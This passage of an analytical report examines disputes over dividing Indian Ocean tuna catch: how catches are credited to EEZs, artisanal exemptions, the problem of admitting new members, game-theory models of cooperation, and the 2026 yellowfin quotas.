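Hanich had also offered a compromise in which the coastal state and the flag state would each permanently keep 20 per cent of the catch history. If they could not agree on a transition for the other 60 per cent, it would generate a shared quota, which both could fish in the coastal state's EEZ on terms the coastal state set. Delegates were unsure how anyone would use the shared quota and dropped the idea.

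Any version of the rule also requires members to know where the fish were caught. Many catch reports give only a square on a map, and the larger squares measure five degrees on each side. Near the equator that is about 550 kilometres, much wider than an EEZ, so one square can include both national waters and high seas. The committee's draft method divides each square's catch by area. If 40 per cent of a square lies in an EEZ, 40 per cent of its catch counts as caught there.

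Before the Perth meeting, the secretariat had changed this method in the simulation tool on the chair's instructions, so that catches in overlapping squares counted as high-seas catch unless there was evidence of an access agreement or similar arrangement. In the example, the flag state could then have kept all 100 tonnes. After an objection, all members but one agreed to return to the earlier method.

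That method treats catches reported without position data as high-seas catches, which the attribution rule doesn't cover. A flag state with poor records may therefore keep catch history that it would lose if its records were good, unless the coastal state can produce evidence that the fish were caught in its waters.

Some countries also claim the same waters, and when quota depends on the EEZ, those disputes affect how much fish each country may catch. Mauritius stated in Perth that no other state could receive allocations for the Chagos Archipelago or the island of Tromelin, both of which it claims. France replied that Tromelin is French.

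### States with no catch to count

Crediting coastal states with past catches from their waters does little for a country if few foreign ships fished there, or if few reported their catches. Somalia told the committee that future fishing opportunities should not depend only on "uncorrected historical catch", and that the rules should avoid rewarding overfishing. It wanted members to consider where the tuna live now.

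This would be a good basis for shares if anyone could measure it. But members recognised that the available data don't allow scientists to calculate the biomass (the total weight of the fish) in each EEZ. Australia therefore suggested using the size of the EEZ as a proxy. A member could choose between its catch history and a figure calculated as

(EEZ as a percentage of the commission's area) × (weighting for regional biomass) × (recommended TAC)

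Suppose an EEZ covers 3 per cent of the area and the TAC is 400,000 tonnes. Based on area alone, its share would be 12,000 tonnes. A weighting of 1.5, for a region with a lot of tuna, would raise this to 18,000 tonnes, and a weighting of 0.5 would lower it to 6,000. Australia added the weighting during the meeting, after members pointed out that tuna are not spread evenly over the ocean.

This formula can give a share to a state that has never had a fishing fleet, so it addresses the complaint about missing fleets better than any choice of reference years could. It favours countries with large sea areas, such as Australia itself. A state with a short coast and excellent fishing grounds would gain less, because the weighting reflects a whole region rather than the state's own EEZ.

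Letting each state choose between the two methods creates another problem. Three states might have catch histories of 60, 40 and 0 tonnes and area figures of 10, 15 and 20 tonnes. If each picks the larger number, they claim 120 tonnes from a quota of 100. The committee would then have to cut each claim by a sixth, leaving 50, 33 and 17 tonnes. The third state's share would come from the two states with long catch histories, and they can work this out beforehand.

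One member wanted to restrict the proxy to coastal states with no catch history. That would limit the others' losses, but a state with a history of 5 tonnes and an area figure of 20 would get only 5, while a neighbour that had never fished could claim 20. Another member doubted that the size of an EEZ indicates anything about a country's interest in fishing.

Members agreed that an independent scientist should examine the method, if they could find money outside the regular budget. According to IOTC's *Report of the 30th Session of the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission* (2026), the commission supported more work on it in May 2026, "alongside historical catches". This wording matters to the distant-water side because it means the proxy would supplement catch history rather than replace it.

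### Article 24 and the small boats

Article 24 of the Fish Stocks Agreement requires states to take the special requirements of developing countries into account when they adopt conservation measures. These include dependence on the fish, access for subsistence and small-scale fishers, and the need to avoid shifting a disproportionate burden of conservation onto developing states. The article does not define "disproportionate" or rule out any particular way of dividing a catch, though coastal states sometimes treat it as a ban on formulas that favour rich fleets.

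Both sides can therefore use the article. If every country cuts its catch by a sixth, a distant-water state can call the burden proportionate because everyone cuts the same share. A developing state can reply that a sixth of its catch may be food and wages for coastal villages, and that it also gives up the growth it had planned. The article supports the case for a special reserve of quota but does not determine whether 10 or 25 per cent would be enough.

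India takes the argument furthest and wants artisanal and small-scale fishing inside EEZs permanently excluded from quotas, citing Article 24. Its proposed exclusion would cover every vessel under 24 metres that fishes only in its own country's waters. India says these boats provide food and work for millions of coastal households, and that a quota system designed for industrial fleets would seriously harm them. Several coastal states added that rules for small boats close to shore would intrude on their sovereignty.

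The problem is that this might cover a large share of the catch. The secretariat estimated that about 40 per cent of the catch of the five main species is classed as "artisanal/coastal", but warned that the data are very poor and the true figure is probably higher. IPNLF puts the artisanal part of the commission's catch at 50 per cent. Subsistence fishing alone would account for much less, but nobody has a reliable figure for that either.

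An exemption of this size could defeat the limit. Say the TAC is 100 tonnes and exempt boats catch 40 of them. If their catch grows by 5 per cent a year, it reaches 65 tonnes after ten years. To keep the total within the limit, the other fleets would have to cut their catch from 60 tonnes to 35. Some members raised this concern in Perth, and some feared that governments would label large vessels "artisanal" to avoid quotas.

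The committee's draft text is meant to close that loophole by requiring several characteristics at once. The boats must be small (the maximum length and tonnage are still blank), their owners must generally operate them, and the fish must be mainly for domestic consumption. The coastal state would estimate how much these boats catch, and that amount would be set aside. If their catch exceeded that amount by more than 20 per cent for three years in a row, the commission would review the special treatment.

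The draft has not settled whether the set-aside comes "from within" the state's own allocation, which could matter even more. Suppose a country has an allocation of 30,000 tonnes and its small boats catch 20,000. If the set-aside comes out of the allocation, 10,000 tonnes are left for larger vessels. If it is separate, larger vessels can use the full 30,000, and the country may catch 50,000 tonnes in all.

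Coastal states have also not always acknowledged that they face a choice between counting small boats' catches toward their quota claims and exempting those boats from the quota. A state that did both would benefit twice from the same fish. Somalia avoided the problem by asking the committee to keep artisanal catch data out of the industrial quota system, but a country with a large artisanal fleet might lose a lot of its catch history that way.

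Members agreed in Perth to gather information, describe which fisheries deserve special treatment, calculate those fisheries' catch, and only then decide what the treatment should be. This order is sensible, but it could take a long time, and some members won't negotiate over shares until the process is finished. In May 2026 the commission gave members five more years to submit certain historical data, and noted that this might delay the committee's work.

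### European ships under coastal flags

The talks pit coastal states against distant-water states, but some ships have ties to both. In a statement carried by Baird Maritime's *Europeche* in May 2026, the Europêche Tuna Group, which represents the European industry, said that European companies operate 41 vessels in the Indian Ocean. Some fly the flags of France, Italy or Spain, and others those of developing coastal states, including Seychelles, Mauritius, Kenya, Tanzania and Oman.

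The industry group cites these links to defend the fleet's place in the region. By its own count, the vessels employ more than 1,500 fishers from African, Caribbean and Pacific countries and support 10,000 indirect jobs in processing. It also argued that the European fleet's conservation efforts and "sacrifices" should count when the commission divides the yellowfin catch.

For catch history, these ships raise the question of whose past it is. Imagine a vessel that a Spanish company owns and that catches 100 tonnes a year in one coastal state's EEZ. It flies the Spanish flag for five years and the coastal state's flag for the next five. There are at least three ways to divide the 1,000 tonnes:

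| Rule | European Union | Coastal state |
|---|---|---|
| By flag at the time | 500 t | 500 t |
| By waters (*Y* = 100, after the transition) | 0 t | 1,000 t |
| By owner | 1,000 t | 0 t |

The committee's draft assigns catch history by a ship's flag and the waters where it fished, regardless of who owns it. This is easier to administer, because flags are on record and companies can have owners in several countries. But a coastal state may get credit for the catch of a company in which its citizens hold few shares, and the European Union would keep credit for the early catches of a ship that has since left its register.

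Coastal states probably disagree among themselves, because a country that has attracted large foreign-owned vessels to its flag has catch history to protect, while one without such vessels gains more from quotas based on EEZ size or equal shares. Shipowners and their home governments can also have different interests. If quota moved to coastal states, a European company might keep fishing by reflagging its vessels or buying access. Its home country could lose jobs and tax revenue even if the company caught as much tuna as before.

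Chartering makes catch records even harder to interpret, because a coastal state can hire a foreign ship without changing the ship's flag. The European Union proposed more detailed rules on chartering in May 2026. Several members said the rules would burden coastal states that rely on hired ships, and some questioned whether the flag state should be responsible for a chartered vessel in another state's EEZ. The commission put off a decision.

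### Whether to go on talking

By early 2026 some members had lost patience with the committee. Its post of second vice-chair was vacant, and nobody volunteered for it in Zanzibar or Perth. Hanich gave the Perth meeting four options: revise the work plan, give the committee a narrower focus, close it, or let members send him the shares they wanted, with reasons, so that he could draft a proposal. The last option would at least have shown how much their claims differed. Some members thought it was too early for numbers, and the members chose none of the four options.

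Members who doubted the committee's value pointed to the catch limits the commission had already set for the three tropical tunas. Some had also used these limits to defend catch history, since the commission had relied on it when assigning them. This is a poor argument about fairness, because it justifies one history-based division with another that was meant to be temporary. The limits matter more for bargaining power, because a member that can accept its interim limit loses little if the committee fails.

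The European fleet seems to be in that position. After the commission adopted new yellowfin limits in May 2026, Baird Maritime's *Europeche* quoted the industry group's president, Xavier Leduc, as saying that the EU quota "was preserved" while coastal fisheries had room to develop. Several coastal states see temporary limits differently, and told the committee that they need predictable shares before they can invest in boats and ports for the long term.

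At the same session in May, the commission listed the issues members had failed to resolve after more than 15 years: who gets credit for past catches, jurisdiction, the treatment of small-scale fishing, and the special requirements of developing coastal states. These are nearly all the issues the committee exists to settle. Some members wanted to close the committee immediately, and others were willing to give it another year. Some warned that failure could lead countries to seek arrangements outside the commission.

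They agreed to one more online session. IOTC's *17th Meeting of the Technical Committee on Allocation Criteria (TCAC)* gives the dates as 13 and 14 October 2026, so there is no result as of 7 October. Delegates have to decide whether a new work plan is possible and whether the in-person meeting that India has offered to host in February 2027 is worth holding. They are not due to settle any shares at this session.

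## What happens when a new country wants a share

The Indian Ocean talks are mainly a dispute among existing members of the commission. Once the members have divided the fish, another country may want to join. If they refuse it, it may fish on the high seas outside their rules. If they admit it, each of them gets a smaller share of any future recovery in the stock, and so has less reason to make sacrifices for that recovery.

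Suppose countries A and B share a depleted stock that yields 80 tonnes a year, or 40 for each. They halve their catches for four years, so each gives up 80 tonnes, and the stock recovers until it yields 120 tonnes a year. If A and B have the stock to themselves, each gets 20 tonnes a year more than before and makes up its losses in four years. But the recovery may also attract country C. If A and B admit C with an equal share, they are back at 40 tonnes each and never make up the 160 tonnes they gave up between them. If C gets only 10 per cent, A and B get 54 tonnes each and make up their losses in almost six years.

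Refusing C might not help A and B. If C caught 40 tonnes a year on the high seas anyway, they would have to keep to 40 tonnes each or let the stock decline again, and they would have no say over how much C caught the following year.

Economists call this the new member problem, and Kaitala and Munro were among the first to analyse it, in the 1990s. In *Fish Wars on the High Seas*, McKelvey, Sandal and Steinshamn distinguish it from the "interloper problem" of controlling vessels from countries that don't join. They discuss both in connection with the commissions' lack of coercive powers.

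### What the law offers a newcomer

Article 8 of the Fish Stocks Agreement (United Nations, 1995) reserves the fish for states that accept a commission's rules, but it lets any state with a "real interest" join the commission. Under Article 17, a state that stays outside may not authorise its vessels to fish for these stocks, and members must deter vessels that undermine the rules.

This binds only the states that have accepted it, because under Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without its consent. A country that has joined neither the Agreement nor the commission therefore keeps its freedom to fish on the high seas, subject to the general duties in the Law of the Sea Convention. A technical paper from the FAO, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, classes such fishing as "unregulated" rather than illegal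 when it goes against a commission's rules. Before the Agreement, nobody controlled this fishing effectively, and outsiders could profit from the members' restraint, which economists call free riding.

The meaning of "real interest" is also still unsettled. Serdy (2011), in *Postmodern International Fisheries Law, or We Are All Coastal States Now*, reports that negotiators tried and failed to define it twice in the late 1990s, once for a new treaty on the southeast Atlantic and once in a working group of the Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization (NAFO). Serdy cites a warning by another lawyer, E. J. Molenaar, that a state excluded by a very narrow definition would have no duty to refrain from fishing. Members would then have no justification for boarding its vessels or taking other measures against them.

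A state can also have the right to join and still get nothing to catch. Article 10 requires members to agree on how they will accommodate the fishing interests of new members, but it promises no minimum quota. Article 11 lists what they must take into account when they decide on a newcomer's rights:

- the condition of the stocks and the amount of fishing that already takes place
- the interests, fishing patterns and practices of new and existing members
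- what each of them has contributed to conservation, data and research
- the needs of coastal communities that depend mainly on these stocks
- the needs of coastal states whose economies depend overwhelmingly on marine life
- the interests of developing states in the region whose waters contain the stocks

The listed criteria have no weights, and members can also consider others. If a poor coastal state applies when the stock is overfished, the condition of the stock is a reason for a small quota, while the state's poverty and location are reasons for a larger one. A distant-water newcomer would have fewer criteria in its favor, because it has no coastal claim and has had little chance to contribute to the commission's conservation and research.

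### Serdy and the abstention doctrine

According to Serdy, states already in a fishery are now trying to shut newcomers out, and most of these states share some responsibility for depleting it. He finds an "uncomfortable resemblance" between their arguments and the abstention doctrine, which the United States promoted in the 1950s. Under that doctrine, a country that had not fished a stock was supposed to stay away from it if other countries already used it fully and were studying and regulating it. The United States, Canada and Japan applied the doctrine in a 1952 North Pacific treaty, in which Japan agreed not to fish certain stocks of salmon, halibut and herring.

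The Japanese jurist Shigeru Oda, whom Serdy quotes, called the doctrine "completely contrary to the concept of freedom of the high seas" and compared it to gaining title to property through long use. The doctrine never became a general rule of law. The three countries amended their treaty in 1978, after the United States and Canada had extended their fishing zones to 200 miles and no longer needed it to protect most of the fish near their coasts.

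Serdy's most damaging point is that the old doctrine would at least have required the countries it protected to restore a depleted stock to the size that produces the maximum sustainable yield. He argues that members of today's commissions want to exclude others but have been collectively unwilling to restore stocks to that level, although current law also requires it.

He also thinks that commissions define cooperation by outsiders in a self-serving way. In 2003, for instance, the southern bluefin tuna commission created a status for cooperating non-members. Applicants had to promise in writing every year to abide by all the commission's decisions. The northeast Atlantic commission set a similar condition. An outsider that makes such a promise also accepts the existing division of the fish, which may give it little or nothing. The Atlantic tuna commission (ICCAT) once took a milder approach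 with Taiwan, sending it a list of the specific decisions it was expected to follow.

Some newcomers have fished before. Norway told ICCAT in 1998 that it had developed tuna fisheries in the 1950s but stopped in 1986, when the fish no longer migrated to its waters. It was studying whether they might return. Serdy notes that a rule against returning countries would discourage others from stopping voluntarily, because those that kept fishing could use their later catches to claim larger shares. At the same meeting, Brazil used catch history as an argument against countries with large past catches, equating a country's share of those catches with its "quantitative responsibility" for endangering the stock.

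There are good replies to parts of this critique. Under the abstention doctrine, outsiders were supposed to stay away, while Article 8 gives any state with a real interest the right to join, and Article 11 requires members to consider that state's needs. Members can also argue that nobody will make sacrifices to rebuild a stock if newcomers can take the benefit. Serdy accepts much of this. He doesn't defend open access and thinks international fisheries now need rules to limit entry.

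He objects to the terms on which members exclude others. The argument from incentives is strong for countries like A and B in the example, which gave up 160 tonnes so that the stock could recover. It is much weaker for members that keep overfishing, because they have made no such sacrifice and exclusion only reserves the remaining fish for them. In *The New Entrants Problem in International Fisheries Law*, Serdy (2018) asks whether the winners should compensate those they shut out, and proposes compulsory dispute settlement and more trading of quotas.

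His 2011 claim that the clash between coastal and distant-water states no longer drives international fisheries law is less convincing, because that clash still dominates the Indian Ocean talks fifteen years later. The two conflicts also overlap, because a coastal state that never had a fleet is a newcomer to the fishing even if the tuna have always passed through its waters. In 2000, ICCAT's chairman wrote to more than a dozen outside governments under the commission's measures against unregulated catches, and most were Atlantic coastal states.

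### Why two countries can cooperate and three may not

Game theory, the study of decisions that depend on what others do, can show how much harder an agreement becomes when another country arrives. By the usual test, which Bailey and colleagues describe, an agreement is stable if no member would gain by leaving to fish alone and no outsider would gain by joining.

The standard model starts from the growth formula for a fish stock, *rB*(1 − *B*/*K*). Suppose there are *E* identical boats and each catches a fraction *q* of the stock every year. The stock stops changing when the boats catch exactly what it grows, which happens at

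*B* = *K*(1 − *qE*/*r*)

Each additional boat therefore reduces the stock by the same amount. If a tonne of fish sells for *p* and a boat costs *v* a year to run, each boat earns *pqB* − *v*. Substituting for *B* gives

profit per boat = *a* − *bE*

where *a* = *pqK* − *v* and *b* = *pq*²*K*/*r*. To keep the numbers simple, let *a* be 12 and *b* be 1, so that each boat earns 12 − *E*.

If all countries cooperate, they choose the number of boats, *E*, that gives the largest combined profit, *E*(12 − *E*). They send 6 boats, which earn 6 each, for a total of 36.

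Now suppose one country leaves and the others still act as a single group. Each side chooses the number of boats that earns it the most, given the other side's number. If the other side has *y* boats, a side with *x* boats earns *x*(12 − *x* − *y*), which is largest when *x* = (12 − *y*)/2. Both sides are in the same position, so each ends up with 4 boats. With 8 boats in all, each boat earns 4 and each side earns 16. The country that left earns 16/36, or 4/9, of the profit from full cooperation.

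The fraction does not depend on *a* or *b*. With *g* separate groups, each has *a*/((*g* + 1)*b*) boats and earns 4/(*g* + 1)² of the profit from full cooperation. With two groups, each earns 4/9 of that profit.

If *n* countries cooperate and divide the profit equally, each receives 1/*n* of it. No country gains by leaving as long as 1/*n* is at least 4/9, so *n* can be no larger than 2.25. Two countries can therefore sustain full cooperation, but three cannot:

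| Countries | Profit of each if all cooperate | Profit of one that leaves while the rest stay united | Combined profit if each acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 16 | 32 |
| 3 | 12 | 16 | 27 |
| 5 | 7.2 | 16 | 20 |
| 11 | 3.3 | 16 | 11 |

Cooperation adds 4 to the combined profit of two countries and 25 to that of eleven, but each of the eleven could earn almost five times as much by leaving. Finus, Pintassilgo and colleagues (2008) reach the same general result in a fuller analysis, *Stability and Success of Regional Fisheries Management Organizations*. When more states compete for a stock, full cooperation would bring larger relative gains, but large commissions are less likely to be stable.

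Suppose A and B are cooperating and earning 18 each when C arrives. If they refuse C and keep cooperating, C earns 16 and they earn 8 each. An equal three-way split would raise A and B to 12 each, but C would also get 12, so it would earn more by staying out. If they offer C 16 to join, they have 20 left between them, and either A or B would earn more by leaving.

### What could rescue the agreement

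The result depends on several assumptions that real countries do not always meet. The simplest one to change is that leaving carries no penalty. Members could, for example, close their ports or markets to the defector's fish. With three countries, a penalty of 4 would remove the gain from leaving. The penalty would have to grow with the number of members, to almost 13 for eleven countries.

The model also assumes that the others stay united after one country leaves. This is doubtful in the three-country case, because the two that remain earn 8 each if they stay together, but all three countries earn 9 each if those two separate too. A country that foresaw the break-up would stay, because it earns 12 inside the agreement and would earn 9 outside. Fear of a general collapse can therefore hold an agreement together, if governments look that far ahead and believe the collapse would happen.

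Side payments don't help as long as the countries are identical. Each of the three wants at least 16, for a total of 48, but together they earn only 36. Bailey and colleagues describe several formulas for dividing the profit from cooperation, such as the Shapley value, which bases each country's share on what it adds to a coalition. Identical countries all add the same amount, so such a formula still gives each of them 12.

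Differences in cost can change this. Say A's boats still earn 12 − *E*, but boats from B and C cost 3 more to run, so they earn only 9 − *E*. Under full cooperation, A now does all the fishing with 6 boats, makes 36 and pays the others to stay in port. If A left, it would have 5 boats against the others' 2 and would earn 25. If B or C left, it would have only 2 boats against A's 5 and would earn 4. The three countries therefore need 25, 4 and 4 to stay, or 33 in all, which is less than the 36 available. A could pay B and C 5 each and keep 26.

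The payments are essential in this example, because without them B and C would earn nothing if they didn't fish. Dividing the catch through quotas instead would not work, because A could not earn 25 from its boats while B and C earned 4 each from theirs.

Finus and colleagues likewise find that cooperation succeeds more often when states' costs differ more, and less often when the fleets are more efficient overall. The example suggests one reason why efficiency has this effect. If better boats raised A's earnings per boat to 24 − *E* and the others' to 21 − *E*, the same gap of 3 would matter less. The three countries would then want a total of 153 but could earn only 144 together.

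Models of actual fisheries have given mixed results. Bailey and colleagues describe an early study of the Baltic Sea in which the countries' combined earnings from fishing independently exceeded what full cooperation could pay them. Later research with a different sharing rule found that cooperation could produce enough to satisfy every country.

The strength of a newcomer's threat to stay outside an agreement also depends on the size of the stock. Pintassilgo simulated this in *The new member problem in the cooperative management of the Northern Atlantic Bluefin Tuna*, using a model of fish and profits. At the time, the stocks on both sides of the Atlantic were so low that a country could gain little by fishing outside an agreement. But the best plan for the members began with a complete halt to fishing. As the stock recovered and members began to benefit from the halt, the threat from newcomers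 would grow.

Pintassilgo tested two remedies in a model. Requiring newcomers to take over an existing member's place fully protected the agreement if members applied the rule properly. This works much like tradable quota. A waiting period gave members some protection but did not generally stop newcomers from free riding.

Discounting makes waiting unattractive. If a government discounts the future at 5 per cent a year, a profit of 12 a year that starts after ten years is worth only as much as 7.4 a year starting now. In the three-country example, C would earn more than that outside even if everyone acted alone. Serdy also doubts that waiting periods suit governments, which have a "political need for instant gratification".

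### How commissions treat newcomers

NAFO chose to protect its existing members. In a 1999 resolution, it told future members that its stocks were fully allocated. Bailey and colleagues explain that new members could join but should expect only limited opportunities, for example in fisheries not yet divided. Serdy finds that two commissions have documents meant to guide newcomers' expectations.

This gives members some assurance that they will get the extra fish if stocks recover. It also gives a newcomer almost no material reason to join, so it works only if outsiders can't fish profitably or other countries can stop them. NAFO had reason to worry about this, since vessels from Panama, Chile and Mexico had fished its stocks even though those countries weren't members. More recently, the Fish Stocks Agreement has given its parties a legal duty to stay out of fisheries like these as outsiders,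 but the duty is weakest against countries that have refused to join any agreement or organization.

The southern bluefin tuna commission eventually admitted Korea, Taiwan and Indonesia, with quotas of their own. Australia, Japan and New Zealand had divided the catch among themselves while other fleets continued to fish. Serdy mentions anecdotal reports that Taiwanese vessels moved into the fishing grounds after Japanese vessels had filled their quota and left.

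Korea did not join until it had negotiated an allocation it could accept. Serdy suggests that it may have learned to wait from a "bruising experience" as a newcomer at NAFO. Waiting makes sense for such a country because its main bargaining power is its ability to keep fishing outside the organization, and it gives up much of that power, though perhaps not all, when it joins. In 2007 an ICCAT committee recorded an interpretation of the rules that, as Serdy reads it, would have let Belize object to existing measures when it became a member in 2005. A newcomer with that right could join and still refuse the quota others had set for it.

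Taiwan's position was more complicated because most governments do not recognise it as a state. The Fish Stocks Agreement covers such cases under the term "fishing entities", and Article 17 entitles them to benefits in proportion to their commitment to follow the rules. The southern bluefin commission created an extended commission in which Taiwan could take part. In the Indian Ocean, where China is the member, the allocation committee has asked that the simulation tool not apply any criteria for states to the Taiwanese fleet.

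Giving a new country a quota gives it something to lose if it breaks the rules, whereas telling it that all the fish are already allocated does not. But the quota has to come from somewhere, and existing members can be tempted to take more fish from the stock instead of giving up part of their own shares. ICCAT, for example, set a generous total catch for eastern bluefin tuna when it was trying to bring in Libya and Morocco.

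Members of the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission (IOTC) have so far avoided choosing a general rule for newcomers. The IOTC's report of its February 2026 meeting in Perth notes general agreement that only current members should qualify for the baseline, the small part of each catch limit that members would divide equally. The commission could deal with newcomers case by case when they apply to join, under a separate part of the scheme.

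Reserving the baseline protects only a very small amount of fish. With a limit of 400,000 tonnes and a baseline of 5 to 10 per cent, letting in a 30th member on equal terms would take between 23 and 46 tonnes from each existing member. A newcomer with a long catch history, or with a lot of tuna in its waters, could claim much more from the largest part of the quota, and the committee has not decided how to treat such a claim.

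Deciding case by case would let the commission treat a poor coastal state differently from another distant-water fleet, as Article 11 seems to require. But a country thinking about joining could not know what quota to expect, which would give it another reason to build up its catch before it applied.

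## Indian Ocean yellowfin tuna: ten years of limits and objections

Disagreement over shares can also weaken the limit on the total catch. Members may delay setting a total until they know their shares, raise it until it covers everyone's claims, or adopt it and let those who dislike their shares opt out. Yellowfin tuna in the Indian Ocean is a good test because the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission has limited catches since 2016 without agreeing on a permanent way to divide them.

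Each effect should produce different evidence. If there was delay, the total catch limit should have come years after the scientific warning. If members raised the total to fit their claims, it should exceed the scientists' advice, and the size of the quotas should account for the difference. If exemptions are to blame, countries that objected should have taken most of the extra catch.

### Percentage cuts and a first total

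The Indian Ocean Tuna Commission (IOTC) adopted the first limits in 2016, after an assessment in 2015, according to *On an interim plan for rebuilding the Indian Ocean yellowfin tuna stock* (2026), a proposal to the commission by Tanzania, Kenya and Mauritius. Resolution 16/01 required members to cut their catches by a percentage from the level in a base year, but it set no total catch limit for the ocean.

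This spared the members an open argument about shares, but a percentage cut also sets shares by past catch. Without a limit on the total catch, cuts by some fleets don't guarantee a smaller total. If the fleets under the rule go from 300,000 tonnes to 270,000 while the others grow from 100,000 to 140,000, the total catch rises by 10,000 tonnes even though every fleet has obeyed the rule.

Five years later, in June 2021, members agreed on a total catch limit of 401,000 tonnes, the news site Saving Seafood (2021) reported. By late July, six of them had announced that they would object: Indonesia, Oman, India, Iran, Madagascar and Comoros. The Global Tuna Alliance, an association of companies in the tuna trade, warned that the commission's agreements "may be futile".

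Indonesia later withdrew its objection, and Comoros now has a limit under the plan. A secretariat circular, IOTC (2025), shows that Resolution 21/01 took effect in December 2021 for everyone except India, Iran, Madagascar, Oman and Somalia.

These five still had some obligations. In IOTC's *Review of Objections* (2026), the secretariat reports advice from FAO lawyers that a member that objects to a rule remains bound by the previous version, if there is one. For yellowfin, that means the 2019 plan or, for a member that also objected to that plan, an older one. The commission was therefore running several yellowfin plans at once by 2025.

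In 2023 the members again failed to agree on quotas for yellowfin or skipjack, according to Saving Seafood (2024). The evidence for delay is mixed, because the commission acted within a year when it could avoid dividing a total, but took five more years to agree on a total and another five to replace it.

Setting a total and leaving the shares for later is also risky, because no country can be blamed when catches exceed the total. Bylett (2026), in *Still no agreement for yellowfin tun allocation*, reports that the Atlantic tuna commission still can't agree on shares of its yellowfin, and that catches have exceeded the total for 12 years.

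### What the exempt fleets caught

The Indian Ocean yellowfin catch reached 489,742 tonnes in 2024, although most members with yellowfin and bigeye limits stayed within them that year, according to IOTC's report of its May 2026 session. The 2021 plan's limits for 2026 add up to about 332,000 tonnes, with no figures listed for the five members that objected. If the 2024 limits were similar, a rough estimate is that 158,000 tonnes, nearly a third of the catch, fell outside the plan's limits and came from those five and any other members that overfished.

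By contrast, the proposal by Tanzania, Kenya and Mauritius gives the previous year's catch, for 2023, as 400,950 tonnes. That is almost exactly the total that members had agreed in 2021, even though the plan didn't bind the same five countries then either. Exempting them made an overshoot possible, but other fleets may have caught less than they were allowed, or the figures may be wrong. Some members have revised their catch data substantially, and others complained in May 2026 about the effect on stock assessments.

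### A total made from quotas

In 2026, South Africa proposed a replacement for the 2021 plan. The draft, *On establishing interim catch limits for yellowfin tuna* (IOTC, 2026), set a total allowable catch (TAC) of 429,261 tonnes. The scientists had estimated the maximum sustainable yield at 421,000 tonnes, with a range of 416,000 to 430,000, and advised a TAC no higher than 421,000. The draft's TAC was already above their advice, though within the range of their estimate.

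The commission adopted an amended version on a show of hands, with 21 members in favour, 1 against and 4 abstaining. IOTC's *Resolution 26/01 On establishing interim catch limits for yellowfin tuna* (2026) sets the TAC at 436,867 tonnes for 2027 and 2028. The table compares the quotas in tonnes, with limits under the 2021 plan taken from the rival proposal:

| Member | 2026 limit, 2021 plan | South Africa's draft | Resolution 26/01 | Change from draft |
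|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 73,078 | 70,533 | 73,078 | +2,545 |
| Maldives | 47,195 | 43,333 | 47,195 | +3,862 |
| Indonesia | 45,426 | 41,819 | 45,426 | +3,607 |
| Iran | none | 38,200 | 42,000 | +3,800 |
| Seychelles | 39,577 | 39,000 | 39,577 | +577 |
| Sri Lanka | 33,123 | 32,045 | 33,245 | +1,200 |
| India | none | 29,089 | 25,000 | −4,089 |
| Oman | none | 35,763 | 25,000 | −10,763 |
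| Yemen | 16,474 | 20,500 | 20,500 | 0 |
| China and Taiwan | 10,557 | 12,783 | 15,329 | +2,546 |
| Somalia | none | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| All others | 66,522 | 61,197 | 65,517 | +4,320 |
| Total | 331,953 | 429,261 | 436,867 | +7,606 |

Members seem to have started from the quotas and added them up to get the new TAC. The TAC of 436,867 tonnes is exactly the sum of the quotas plus 4,000 tonnes for members that catch very little, and South Africa's draft adds up in the same way, to within a tonne. Shares of a fixed total would add up too, but no scientist recommended this total, and most of the quotas are either round numbers or old limits.

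Seven members kept, to the tonne, the limits that the 2021 plan had set for them for 2026. South Africa had wanted to cut these limits by between 1.5 per cent (Seychelles) and 9 per cent (Korea), with the cuts for the European Union, the Maldives, Indonesia, Pakistan and Japan falling in between. The negotiators seem to have treated existing limits as a minimum, added quotas for the countries they wanted to bring back in, and accepted whatever total resulted.

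The quota increases between the draft and the final text totalled about 22,500 tonnes. Two thirds of that came from lowering the quotas of India and Oman, and the rest came from the higher TAC. The Maldives gained the most. *Maldives chairs tuna commission, watches EU walk away with larger quota* (Moosa, 2026) contrasts the Maldives' quota with the EU's much larger one, but both parties defended what they already had, and the Maldives recovered more from the draft's cuts.

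The result is 15,867 tonnes, or 3.8 per cent, above the scientists' central estimate of 421,000 tonnes, and 6,867 tonnes above the top of their range. Members would not accept even the small cut, about 3.6 per cent of each quota, needed to keep to the central estimate. The cut would have been some 2,650 tonnes for the European Union and about 220 tonnes for Kenya.

Tanzania, Kenya and Mauritius complained that about seven members held 80 per cent of the limits under the 2021 plan because it relied on historical catch. This is correct, but six of those seven are coastal states around the Indian Ocean, and only the European Union comes from outside. The three countries proposed their own table, which would have raised the limits of mid-sized members by 25,776 tonnes, including 18,333 tonnes for themselves. With the 68,972 tonnes set aside for the remaining members, the limits in their proposal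 added up to 426,000 tonnes, although its text capped the catch at 421,000.

The International Seafood Sustainability Foundation (ISSF) was concerned that the adopted measure did not fully follow the scientific advice. Supporters replied in Malé that the 2024 catch was far higher than this TAC, which would therefore cut the catch by about 53,000 tonnes if members complied. They also hoped to bring all the fleets back under one rule. This is a serious argument. A total of 421,000 tonnes that did not bind Iran and Oman could easily have led to a larger catch than a total of 436,867 tonnes that did, so raising the total may have been necessary to reduce the exemptions.

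The resolution still leaves room for catches above the TAC, however. Oman has until the end of 2031 to reduce its catch to 25,000 tonnes and must try to cut it by 20 per cent a year. If it started from 60,000 tonnes (an invented figure), it would still catch 48,000 after the first cut, 23,000 more than the TAC accounts for. Oman also got permission to register a second supply vessel, a ship that tends the floating devices fishermen use to attract tuna. According to the European industry's statement in Baird Maritime, Oman promised to withdraw its objection to the rules on those devices. Quota appears to have been only one part of a package deal.

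The ten members with small catches have no quotas. The total allowable catch includes 4,000 tonnes for all of them together, but each may catch 3,000 tonnes a year without consequence, which adds up to 30,000. Unless the commission decides otherwise, a member that exceeds 3,000 tonnes two years in a row gets a quota equal to the lowest current one, Japan's 4,003 tonnes, so a small fleet can gain a quota by fishing more.

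### Penalties for overfishing and for objecting

When a member exceeds its quota, the excess is deducted from its quota two years later. If a member with a quota of 10,000 tonnes catches 12,000 in 2027, its quota for 2029 falls to 8,000. When a member overfishes two years in a row, the deduction rises to 125 per cent of the excess. If the same member catches 13,000 tonnes in 2028, its quota for 2030 falls by 3,750 tonnes.

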